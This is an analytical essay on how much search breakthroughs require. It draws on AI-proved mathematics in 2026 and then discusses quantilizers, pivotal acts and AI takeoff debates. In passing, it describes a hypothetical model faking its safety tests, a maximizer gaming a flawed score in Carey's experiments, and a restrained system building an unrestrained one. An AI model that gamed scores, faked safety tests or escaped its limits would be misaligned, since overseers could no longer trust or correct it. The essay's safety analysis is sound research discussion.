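Philosophers have broadened the question about delay by asking whether a successful science had to reach the same results as ours. The sociologist Andrew Pickering argued that physicists could have developed an equally successful physics without quarks. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking contrasted this view with the belief that any successful physics would have had much the same content. Hacking later suggested that the questions scientists ask depend on history, but that once a question makes sense to them, the answer is largely settled. The mathematics of the Cold War fits this well, because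 Soviet and American mathematicians asked different questions but their theorems did not contradict each other.

In *Darwin Deleted* (2013), the historian Peter Bowler imagines a world in which Darwin dies young. Biologists still accept evolution but explain it in other ways, and natural selection becomes important only in the twentieth century. As evidence, he points out that many biologists around 1900 doubted natural selection even though they had Darwin's book. Kroeber thought others would have replaced Darwin and Wallace almost at once. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Kroeber was writing about who would have had the idea and Bowler mostly about when it would have convinced people.

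Gregory Radick, a historian at Leeds, makes a similar argument about genetics in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023). The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected that real peas do not fall neatly into Mendel's types, and that the effect of an inherited factor depends on its surroundings. He died in 1906, aged 46, before finishing a book on the subject. Radick thinks that if Weldon had lived, biologists might have given single genes less importance. He and Annie Jamieson taught a genetics course along Weldon's lines, and their students ended it less inclined to believe that genes fix a person's traits, unlike students on a conventional course. This is decent evidence that teachers could have presented genetics differently, but not that researchers would have made as much progress.

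Pievani warns that nobody can rerun history to check such claims, and that hindsight makes chance events look inevitable. He adds that nobody knows how many routes to a discovery were available. The number of routes matters because, if a different theory of heredity would have been just as useful as Mendel's, then finding a useful theory was easier than finding Mendel's in particular.

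## What AI-made mathematics shows about the search a breakthrough needs

Anyone with access to an AI model can give it the same open problem twice, whereas nobody can rerun the history of heredity without Mendel. In 2026 AI models solved enough mathematical problems that people could begin to count what historians have to guess, such as how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds.

### Ten problems for $2,000

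Around 1 August the AI company OpenAI published advances that an unreleased model, Astra, had made on ten research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, at the rates for Sol, the company's existing model. Staff used Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Astra then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

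One of the ten is Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns convex shapes (ones without dents) whose centre of mass is the only point inside them with whole-number coordinates. Mathematicians had long known that in two dimensions, the area of such a shape is at most 4.5. Astra proved the corresponding limit for every number of dimensions.

A price of $200 a problem is very cheap, but it covers only the successes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed, though it hadn't spent much on any of them. Brown did not say how many. Like Merton's list of multiples, a list of ten solved problems can't show how rare success is.

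### One problem in eleven

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers on 372 open problems that a model had made progress on, out of about 4,000 it was given. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours and cost $1,100 to $11,000.

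An advance on 372 problems out of 4,000 is about one in 11, or 3.4 bits of selection. Stricter definitions of success raise the figure only a little:

| What counts as success | Problems out of 4,000 | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any advance | 372 | 3.4 |
| A full solution | about 234 | 4.1 |
| An advance with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4.7 |

The choice of problems matters more. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent, or just over 1 bit. They also count 90 apparent solutions among 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. This rate of at least 18 per cent is about twice the overall rate, so important problems were apparently no harder for the model than obscure ones.

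### What 3.4 bits leaves out

The figure describes how often one particular model succeeds, and most of the selection behind that model happened during training. Developers have a model attempt huge numbers of problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. If an early version would have advanced one of these problems in a million, and the finished model advances one in 11, then training supplied about 16.5 bits of selection and the October run supplied the other 3.4.

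The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but a better model can clearly make a result much easier to reach. In 2016, the theoretical computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when players play many copies of a quantum game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls at least at a certain rate as the number of copies grows. Yuen wanted to prove a much faster, exponential fall. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, made little progress when Yuen gave it the problem about a month before the August announcement, but Astra solved it.

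Selection also happens within each attempt. Three hours of computing produces roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (fragments of text), enough for a model to try and discard many ideas. If it tries 1,000 ideas per problem, the chance of success per idea is about 1,000 times smaller (10 bits) than the chance per problem.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has published a partial record of such discarded work. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic reported that in August its model Claude, drawing on decades of human research, raised the share of zeros proved to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. In its account of the search, Anthropic sorted the runs afterwards by purpose. Two supplied the core ideas,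 while 30 were unsuccessful attempts at progress on the hypothesis itself, including some that never ran. Counting only those 32, one run in 16 supplied core ideas, which is 4 bits (log₂ 16).

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses to the October release, includes a complaint from the group theorist Henry Wilton that OpenAI had not explained how it selected its problems or how often its attempts failed. The total of 4,000 addresses part of this complaint, but someone who picks problems that look ready to be solved has already done some of the selection.

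We also don't know how close human mathematicians were to these results. Mowshowitz quotes one insider who found AI results in other fields terrifying, but said that in their own field the AI had usually beaten the only person who had seriously tried the problem in the past decade. Some of these problems may therefore have stayed open mainly because few people worked on them.

### Ten thousand agents

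Neglect can't explain why the Navier–Stokes problem stayed open, since the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution. The equations describe the motion of fluids, and for two centuries nobody could tell whether they always give sensible answers or can "blow up", for example by predicting infinite speeds. In September OpenAI used a swarm of some 10,000 AI agents to prove that they can blow up. Leech and colleagues point out that the October release used three hours of computing per result, which rules out swarms of that size.

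If each of the 10,000 agents had made a separate attempt and one had succeeded, that would be about 13 bits of selection. But agents that share useful results can achieve much more selection than that, like the thief whose lock clicks when each dial is set correctly. The number of agents therefore shows that the problem needed far more computing than most of the October problems, but it doesn't measure how improbable the proof was.

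Humans had also narrowed the search. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing a method called forcing, which uses a term for an outside force acting on the fluid. Most experts left that term out when writing down the problem because they thought it made no difference. Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up the method with the help of Anthropic's models. On 15 August they used it to prove that a simpler set of fluid equations blows up.

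Buckmaster alleged that news of this work reached OpenAI, whose researchers then finished it with a single prompt. OpenAI denied the allegations. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents began with a valuable hint about which version of the problem to attack, and the swarm's effort shows only how much search remained after that. Either way, the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already made the forced version a promising target. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own. Because of the disputed hint and the shared method, the two solutions are a poor example of independent discovery.

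### The same theorem twice

A cleaner test had come in August, when Alpöge gave OpenAI's ten problems to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. In 24 hours it solved five of them, numbers four to eight on the list. Alpöge told the model nothing about OpenAI's proofs, used a generic prompt and kept it off the internet. Mowshowitz adds that both Fable and Sol have also proved, in ordinary chat sessions, that non-sofic groups exist, which was another of the ten results. (Groups are systems of symmetries, and a non-sofic one is a group that finite systems can't approximate in a certain way.)

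Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI should have tried Sol on the same problems with a similar budget before presenting the results as Astra's. That would have been a useful comparison. But Alpöge had an advantage over whoever chose the ten problems, because another model had just shown that they were within reach. Five successes in ten corresponds to 1 bit, compared with 3.4 for the October problems. The models and budgets differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests how much a searcher gains from knowing which problems are ready to be solved.

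Alpöge thought that only the proofs of Ehrhart's conjecture used essentially the same argument. If the proofs of the other four theorems do differ, current models could find at least two proofs of each. That makes proving a theorem easier than finding any particular proof of it. If a theorem has eight equally likely proofs, finding any one of them takes 3 bits less selection than finding a specified one.

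In late July, two human teams had submitted papers even closer together, three hours apart. Both papers proved that an efficient form of unclonable encryption exists without the extra assumptions earlier versions needed. Unclonable encryption uses quantum physics to stop someone from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is revealed. One paper was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California. Both teams credited the core ideas to the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

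Hall explains in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute in Berkeley that month. Ragavan, who had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier, let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that makes models pursue and criticise possible solutions.

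Neither team copied the other, so by the usual definition this is a multiple. But it is much weaker evidence than two discoveries by people who think differently, because two papers produced with the same model mostly show that the problem was easy for that model. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem nine times in ten and every other kind never, and that one problem in ten is of the first kind. It will solve 9 per cent of problems overall. If two attempts were statistically independent, both would succeed on 0.8 per cent of problems. Instead, both will succeed on 8.1 per cent, because a first success means the problem is of the kind the model can solve, and a second attempt will then work nine times in ten.

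Astra and Fable come from different companies, so their agreement is better evidence. They still learned from much of the same mathematical literature, but Newton and Leibniz also had much of their reading in common, and such shared knowledge is a premise of the argument from multiples. The AI cases support that argument for searchers that have absorbed nearly all published mathematics, but they don't show that a mathematician who had read a thousand papers had a reasonable chance of finding the same results.

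### Old techniques in new combinations

Several mathematicians who know the techniques involved think AI proofs mostly combine known ones, which would make the proofs look more like ordinary steps. One of the October results was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which limits how far the zeta function's zeros can be from the critical line. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose methods the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Yuen found that Astra's proof about quantum games started where the 2016 paper had stopped and then used tricks that specialists in other fields probably knew.

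The non-sofic group is a similar case. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge was stunned at first, but less impressed after studying the proof closely.

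Steven Miller of Yeshiva University went further and accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising his research. OpenAI's proof about packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result in the ten problems for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording. Whether or not this was misconduct, anyone who believed the original announcement would have overestimated how far the model had to go.

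A combination of familiar ideas can still be hard to find, because there are so many possible pairs. The two papers behind the non-sofic group were a much likelier pair than most, since they shared an author and a subject. Yet apparently nobody, including Thom, combined them in the seven years before Astra did.

Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. The October release used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. Sauer knew the trick well but still called the solutions "deeply creative". His testimony is good evidence that a combination of known parts can be well outside what the people who know those parts would try.

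### From an overlooked proof to the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof seems to have come from something other than improvements to the October result, which did not cover every zero.

These zeros are complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that it is always 1/2. The October proof showed that it is never more than 7/8 and, by symmetry, never less than 1/8. This limits how far the number of primes below *x* can be from the standard estimate. For *x* = 10¹⁶, the error is at most about 10¹⁴, ignoring smaller factors, and the Riemann hypothesis would lower this to about 10⁸. OpenAI did not obtain the result by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computing.

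Other researchers soon began to narrow the strip. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowers the bound to below 7/8, but also contains a proof that its system of comparisons cannot lower it further. Anyone who judged progress by the width of the strip would have followed a route that apparently does not reach the Riemann hypothesis.

The October release also included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of functions related to the zeta function. Few people paid attention to the proof because the quasi-Riemann result already implied its conclusion. Alpöge noticed that the proof's method resembled one that Sergei Stepanov had used for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

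Stepanov's idea was to count points by building a function that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones. If it has a zero of multiplicity *m* (one repeated *m* times) at each of *N* points, then *mN* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have zeros repeated five times at no more than 20 points. Higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit, but it is hard to get with whole numbers, because the usual check for repeated zeros is to differentiate, and a whole number has no derivative in the ordinary sense.

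The Landau–Siegel proof does not use multiplicity. Alpöge and Claude obtained something like it by chaining theta lifts, a standard way to turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift adding a little more. Claude proposed a chain whose length is the square root of the range of numbers under study, or 1,000 lifts for numbers up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

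*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline in which the proof of the full hypothesis came 41 days after the OpenAI proof. Part of the search was human. Alpöge recognised the right starting point among hundreds of papers and guided Claude towards a suitable setting, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The most useful step in the chain looked minor to nearly everyone when it appeared.

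*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recalls that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said the hypothesis probably needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof seems closer to the second. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives a version of more than 500 pages that relies only on results already in the literature. The prerequisites were therefore available, but mathematicians still had to find a very long and unusual route through them. Just before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035.

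The length of a first proof can exaggerate the difficulty of its ideas. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean. A group at Anthropic cut them to about 76,000 within five days, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros shrank even further. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford found a simpler version in conversation with Astra. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then shortened it to three pages using more elementary, classical methods.

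That three-page proof suggests that a short, elementary proof can still be hard to find. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said that he and others had spent decades trying to prove the same result. If their work amounted to 250 researcher-years, a success rate of one per 250 researcher-years would correspond to about 8 bits. The true figure may be much higher, since they never succeeded.

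### Fields without a proof checker

A searcher can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct. Scott Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. This was fairly easy for the quasi-Riemann result, whose formal statement takes nine lines. Rubinstein also checked the statements behind the Riemann proof and used a second, independently written program to verify the proof itself.

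Most sciences have no test this reliable, and an imperfect test misleads more often when good ideas are rare. Consider a laboratory test that passes every good idea but also 5 per cent of bad ones. If 372 ideas out of 4,000 are good, about 181 bad ones will also pass, so a third of the apparent successes will be false. If only four are good, about 200 bad ones will pass, and 98 per cent of the apparent successes will be false. A mediocre test can therefore be good enough for the first search, which needs 3 or 4 bits, but not for the second, which needs about 10.

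Attempts also cost more outside mathematics. A 3.4-bit search takes about eleven attempts, and a large research programme could afford eleven experiments at $1 million each. Ten thousand would cost $10 billion. Computer simulation can replace some experiments, but only where it is accurate enough to trust.

The biggest difference may come earlier, in training. Commentators Mowshowitz quotes attribute the rapid progress in mathematics largely to answers being easy to verify. A model for drug discovery has far fewer confirmed answers to learn from, so more of the selection would have to happen after someone poses the problem, when each attempt is expensive. Williams thinks the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Mowshowitz is less sure, because AI already helps programmers and security researchers a lot, even though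 their checks are much weaker than Lean. A program that passes its tests may still be badly written, but the tests catch enough mistakes for the search to continue.

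## What this implies for AI systems with limited optimization

An AI company that gives a model eleven tries at a problem and keeps the one that works applies a few bits of selection, much as a quantilizer does. The fourth premise is that a system could do transformative work with selection no stronger than this at each step. Even if it could, keeping selection this weak would be of little use unless it also limited harm. Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers shows how much it limits harm.

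### What a quantilizer guarantees

Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of an action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability when a quantilizer chooses. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of the action, meaning any harm that the measure of success leaves out. Nobody has to know what *c* is, but it can't be negative. Then:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q*

*Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)/*q*

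expected cost under *Q* ≤ (expected cost under *P*)/*q*

The first line holds because a quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction *q* and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/*q*. Multiplying both sides by the cost gives the second line, and summing over all actions gives the third.

Every extra bit of selection therefore doubles the limit. Suppose one ordinary action in a billion causes a disaster. With 10 bits, about the number estimated from Merton's list for a field of 1,000 researchers, the chance of disaster is at most about one in a million. With 30 bits, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

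No other design can guarantee the same limit on hidden cost and have a higher expected score. If a system made any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as people do, all the hidden cost might come from that action, and the cost could exceed the limit. In his 2019 essay *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey points out that this rules out the obvious alternative of maximizing a mixture of the score and resemblance to human behaviour, because such a system can still settle on a single action that people almost never take.

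A simple approximation is to draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution and carry out the best one. Its harm can't exceed the total for all 1,000, so on average it is at most 1,000 times that of a single random draw. If harms simply add up, carrying out the best of 1,000 researchers' plans is no more harmful on average than carrying out all of them.

This assumes that somebody can draw from the right distribution. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI likewise called training a quantilizer an open problem. A model trained to predict what people write might be a good enough source for a search of 3 or even 10 bits, but nobody could draw enough samples for a search of 60 bits.

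The guarantee also limits only hidden harm, not the loss of hidden good. Suppose a researcher's average project does 100 units of unforeseen good and 100 of unforeseen harm. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the harm to 1,000 and lose all of the good. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. He thinks fully general, autonomous work can have such effects.

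Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple games, using recordings of human players as the base distribution. In one game, the player controls a hopping robot that should travel forward without falling. Carey deliberately used a flawed score based on how far the robot leaned forward, and the system that maximized this score made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games. But in two of them they did somewhat worse than plain imitation, and in the hopping game only the quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent of recordings clearly beat imitation. These tests were small, but they suggest that mild selection may gain very little over copying people.

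### Six steps in a row

A breakthrough usually takes many choices. Suppose a system makes six, each with *q* = 1/10. Each choice can make an action up to ten times more likely than under the base distribution, so the whole sequence can become up to 1,000,000 times more likely. A single choice among complete six-step plans with *q* = 1/1,000,000 could do the same. This is why ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly, a problem MIRI has acknowledged.

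The limit is much lower if harm adds up over the steps. Let *c* now be the most harm that ordinary behaviour causes on average in one step, from any state the system reaches. Each of the six choices then causes at most 10*c*, for a total of at most 60*c*. This is ten times the limit for ordinary researchers, who would have caused at most 6*c*. For the single choice among complete plans, the limit is 6,000,000*c*.

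The difficult condition is "from any state the system reaches". Suppose ordinary researchers get into a dangerous situation after five steps only once in 100,000 attempts, and ordinary behaviour there causes 1,000 units of harm. Their average harm from this situation is 0.01 units. Five mild choices could lead a system there every time, and the sixth could raise the harm to 10,000 units, a million times the ordinary average. The formula still holds, but *c* is now at least 1,000 because it has to cover a situation that people hardly ever face.

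In a stranger example from Taylor, a program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and another computer happens to record the decisions as ones and zeros. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as software. Each decision is ordinary, since a person might have made either choice, but together they could form the code of a dangerous AI. If every decision but the last already matches that code, a coin toss has an even chance of completing it. Here too, earlier choices have led to a state where ordinary behaviour is no longer safe.

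People might notice a danger and stop, but selection also makes stopping less likely. Suppose a laboratory accidentally makes a dangerous microbe, and 95 per cent of researchers would stop while 5 per cent would carry on. If carrying on scores higher, it makes up half of the top tenth of actions, so a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from that tenth, would carry on half the time. A chain of ordinary steps is therefore safe only if its outcomes are safe, and somebody other than the system has to check those.

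### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky doubts that a system this restrained could do enough to matter. In 2022 he argued that the first people to build a very powerful AI will have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that kills us. His example is an AI that designs microscopic machines to destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation.

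He also denies that there are any weak pivotal acts. If something easy and safe were enough, people could do it now without AI, and they haven't. So a pivotal act must be something people can't work out for themselves, and an AI that can work it out can also do things nobody wants. In the terms used here, pivotal acts are in the far tail of human behaviour, where a quantilizer's guarantee is useless.

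This repeats the cancer argument and has the same weakness, which is that a prerequisite may be missing. People may also be unable to do something only because it takes too much work. No AI company could carry out a task that needs a million competent people for a year, but the task might contain no step that a competent person would find strange. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that nobody knows how to build his machines with any number of people, and that there may be little time, since he expects several rivals to be able to build something equally dangerous about two years after the leader.

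Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, rejects the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks well-behaved AI systems could lower the risk by many ordinary means, none of which has to be decisive, such as advancing safety research, demonstrating the dangers convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would have used to grow. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. This expectation is very close to the fourth premise.

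Christiano's list is more plausible as a description of how people usually reduce risks. But it does not meet Yudkowsky's demand for something that still works if one reckless company ignores the research and the demonstrations. Whether transformative work needs the far tail depends partly on whether governments would restrain that company, and the history of discovery offers little evidence on whether they would.

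### Many small gains

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for small steps the longest. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution, with each technology a starting point for the next. Gears led to the steam engine, and the steam engine led to the railway. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson describes innovation as mostly many small, fairly independent lumps, with occasional larger ones that move the overall curve only slightly. He takes a similar view of intelligence, suggesting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that even an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

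Hanson is probably right about the overall curve, but a smooth curve is weak evidence that the individual steps are easy. If an average year brings 10,000 independent innovations, chance will typically move the count by only about 100, or 1 per cent. The total would look as steady if each innovation had been 20 bits out for its inventor instead of 3. Small average steps also don't rule out important leaps, which supplied about two-fifths of the improvement in the programming contests.

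In a long written discussion in 2021, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would be gradual. His basic argument was that before anyone has an incredibly capable AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. As a test, he proposed that if progress is gradual, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

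Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology can have almost none of the effect. The first nuclear reactor was nearly the same machine an hour before it started a chain reaction, but it did nothing useful then. Chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but nothing close to a space programme. Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things, while AI companies do select for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more evenly.

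The reactor is a good example of a threshold but a poor example of the far tail, because its last step was only to pull out a control rod a little further. Like the superconductors of 1987, it shows that a step can have an enormous effect without being hard to find. Such steps are the best case for a quantilizer's usefulness but may be the worst case for its safety, because *c* can jump from one step to the next. A measurement of the cost of ordinary behaviour around the reactor an hour earlier would have given the wrong figure.

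Both sides restated their views this year. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong user lc went through Yudkowsky's 2022 arguments one by one. lc offered much the same alternatives to a pivotal act as Christiano did, and argued that the sudden gain in ability Yudkowsky warned of has not come, although AI already does a lot of AI research. One commenter replied that ability could rise steadily while danger stays near zero for years and then climbs steeply. In the commenter's example, two or three successive models seem harmless, and the next, only slightly better, fakes its safety tests.

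Another commenter reported that Christiano, the person most associated with the view that progress will be gradual, now gives it only a 40 per cent chance by his own test. This is a significant concession, but it concerns speed, and very fast progress could still consist of ordinary steps.

### A thousand ordinary researchers

One objection to the case for ordinary steps is that a field selects among its researchers' results. Even if each researcher does only ordinary things, a field that keeps one result in 1,000 and builds on it in each of ten rounds has applied about 100 bits of selection. A single researcher, or a single AI that imitates one, would make almost no progress alone.

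This is correct, so an AI system that matched a whole field would not be weakly optimized overall. But it would not necessarily be as dangerous as one that picked a 100-bit plan in one go. A field that tries 1,000 things bears the downsides of all 1,000, and the next round starts from a result that people have had a chance to examine. Those are roughly the conditions under which downsides add up instead of multiplying.

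Research fields also judge results by several measures at once. A new drug has to work, do little harm and withstand scrutiny from rival companies. When journals rely too much on one measure, such as how striking a result is, they publish many findings that nobody can repeat. An AI system that used the same single score in all ten rounds would be much more prone to this kind of error.

Copies of one model are also poor checks on each other. If ten independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in five, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times, but ten copies that overlook the same things will all miss it one time in five. An AI version of a research field would need some of the variety of a real one, which is harder to supply than more copies.

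### Decades of small steps

Ordinary steps have also been slow. It took 41 years to get from the discovery of an abnormal chromosome in Philadelphia to an approved leukaemia drug. If Yudkowsky is right that rivals are about two years behind, a method that takes four decades is too slow to help.

The usual reply is that AI systems can take ordinary steps much faster and in far greater numbers. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains why this could change the pace of progress even if discoveries keep getting harder. The human population grows slowly whatever the economy does, but a larger economy can build more robots. In his illustration, each stage of growth allows ten times as many robot inventors, while the next advance needs only twice as many. If time fell in proportion, each stage would take a fifth as long as the one before, so if the first took ten years, the second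 would take two years and the third less than five months.

Those figures hold only if inventors are the bottleneck. This year's proofs suggest that they were in mathematics. In medicine, cells still need time to grow, and doctors still have to follow patients long enough to see whether a treatment worked. Faster researchers would have shortened the time it took to understand the leukaemia enzyme much more than they would have shortened the trials that followed.

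Carey notes that an AI that only copies human reasoning can become superhuman in speed, but not in the quality of its ideas. He counts this as a disadvantage, though it is a fairly small one if breakthroughs mostly come from ordinary steps.

But speed also reduces the time people have to notice harm. Suppose a system takes 1,000 steps in the time that researchers take ten, with *q* = 1/10 at each step. Its limit over that period is 10,000*c*, compared with 10*c* for the researchers. Selection accounts for a factor of ten in that difference, and the greater number of steps accounts for the remaining factor of 100. A quantilizer doesn't limit the number of steps, so somebody would have to do that as well.

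### Ordinary research finds dangerous things

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium while trying to identify what forms when neutrons strike uranium. Within months, physicists in Paris and New York had independently shown that splitting uranium releases further neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible. This normal science and the multiple discovery that followed led to the atomic bomb in less than seven years.

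A quantilizer offers no protection here, because it only limits harm relative to what ordinary researchers would cause, and in nuclear physics in 1939 that was a great deal. In its defence, it adds few dangers that people wouldn't have met anyway, and people have some experience with the dangers they would have met. Governments control uranium, for example. This is an advantage over a system whose plans nobody has seen before, but only if the controls can keep up with a faster pace of discovery.

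AI research is a hard case for limited optimization. A common worry about any restrained system is that it might achieve its goal by building an unrestrained one. MIRI's answer was that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing the work to a maximizer is very unusual in the base distribution. That is true of most professions, but thousands of people now train AI systems to get the highest score they can, and this would be one of the most common actions in a base distribution drawn from their work. A quantilizer for AI research would need a base distribution that excludes such training, so someone would have to recognise every form of it.

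Training a system to do useful work may also give it dangerous skills. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. In the 2026 discussion, lc thought experience had refuted this in the sense that matters, because companies pay billions for training in particular skills and a model improves much faster at the skill it practises than at everything else. Critics replied that such training works only at the margin, and that each new generation of models is better at nearly everything, so models that are good at programming are also good at law. Both descriptions seem accurate, but the critics' matters more over several years. However, it concerns what a system can do, while a quantilizer limits what it is likely to do. The guarantee would still hold for a system that knew how to make a weapon, as long as the people it imitates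 would almost never make one.

### Problems nobody chose for being solvable

History may also be a biased sample. Christiano, who generally favours the gradual view, concedes that researchers in most fields choose problems that look tractable or only just out of reach. Alignment researchers chose their problem because it is important, and there is no guarantee that it has a solution. Kuhn said much the same about cancer.

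The record of discoveries is also biased because it contains only what people were able to find. If ten million researchers have each tried 1,000 ideas, they have made 10¹⁰ tries, which is about 33 bits of search. An idea that needed 60 bits in a single jump would almost certainly not be among them, however valuable it was. The absence of such ideas from the record is therefore not evidence that we can do without them.

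Historically, problems that looked hopeless have often become solvable after other people's work. Christiano adds that society has put very little effort into alignment so far, so the failures to date are weak evidence that it is unusually hard. He also thinks that in almost every field, checking a proposed solution is much easier than producing one, as a search by small steps requires.

Yudkowsky objects that the most important test can't be repeated. Researchers normally learn from failure, but if a sufficiently powerful AI turns out to be hostile, nobody gets another try. Christiano agrees about that final test but argues that people can study deception and other failures in weaker systems first. Carey left open whether quantilizing could accomplish any task large enough to be pivotal, and said that the answer now depended mainly on experiments.

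One commenter on lc's post argued that automated research had produced stronger published results in AI safety than in making AI more capable, partly because safety experiments need less computing, so a system can try more of them. Someone replied that such results are not central examples of the work needed to align superintelligent systems. Other critics of lc's post argued that models were still poor at conceptual research, and that alignment research depends more on tasks whose solutions are hard to verify. Astra's proofs, which came later, make the claim about conceptual research look too pessimistic. But they don't settle the point about verification, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct, while experts can disagree for years about whether an alignment proposal is a step forward.
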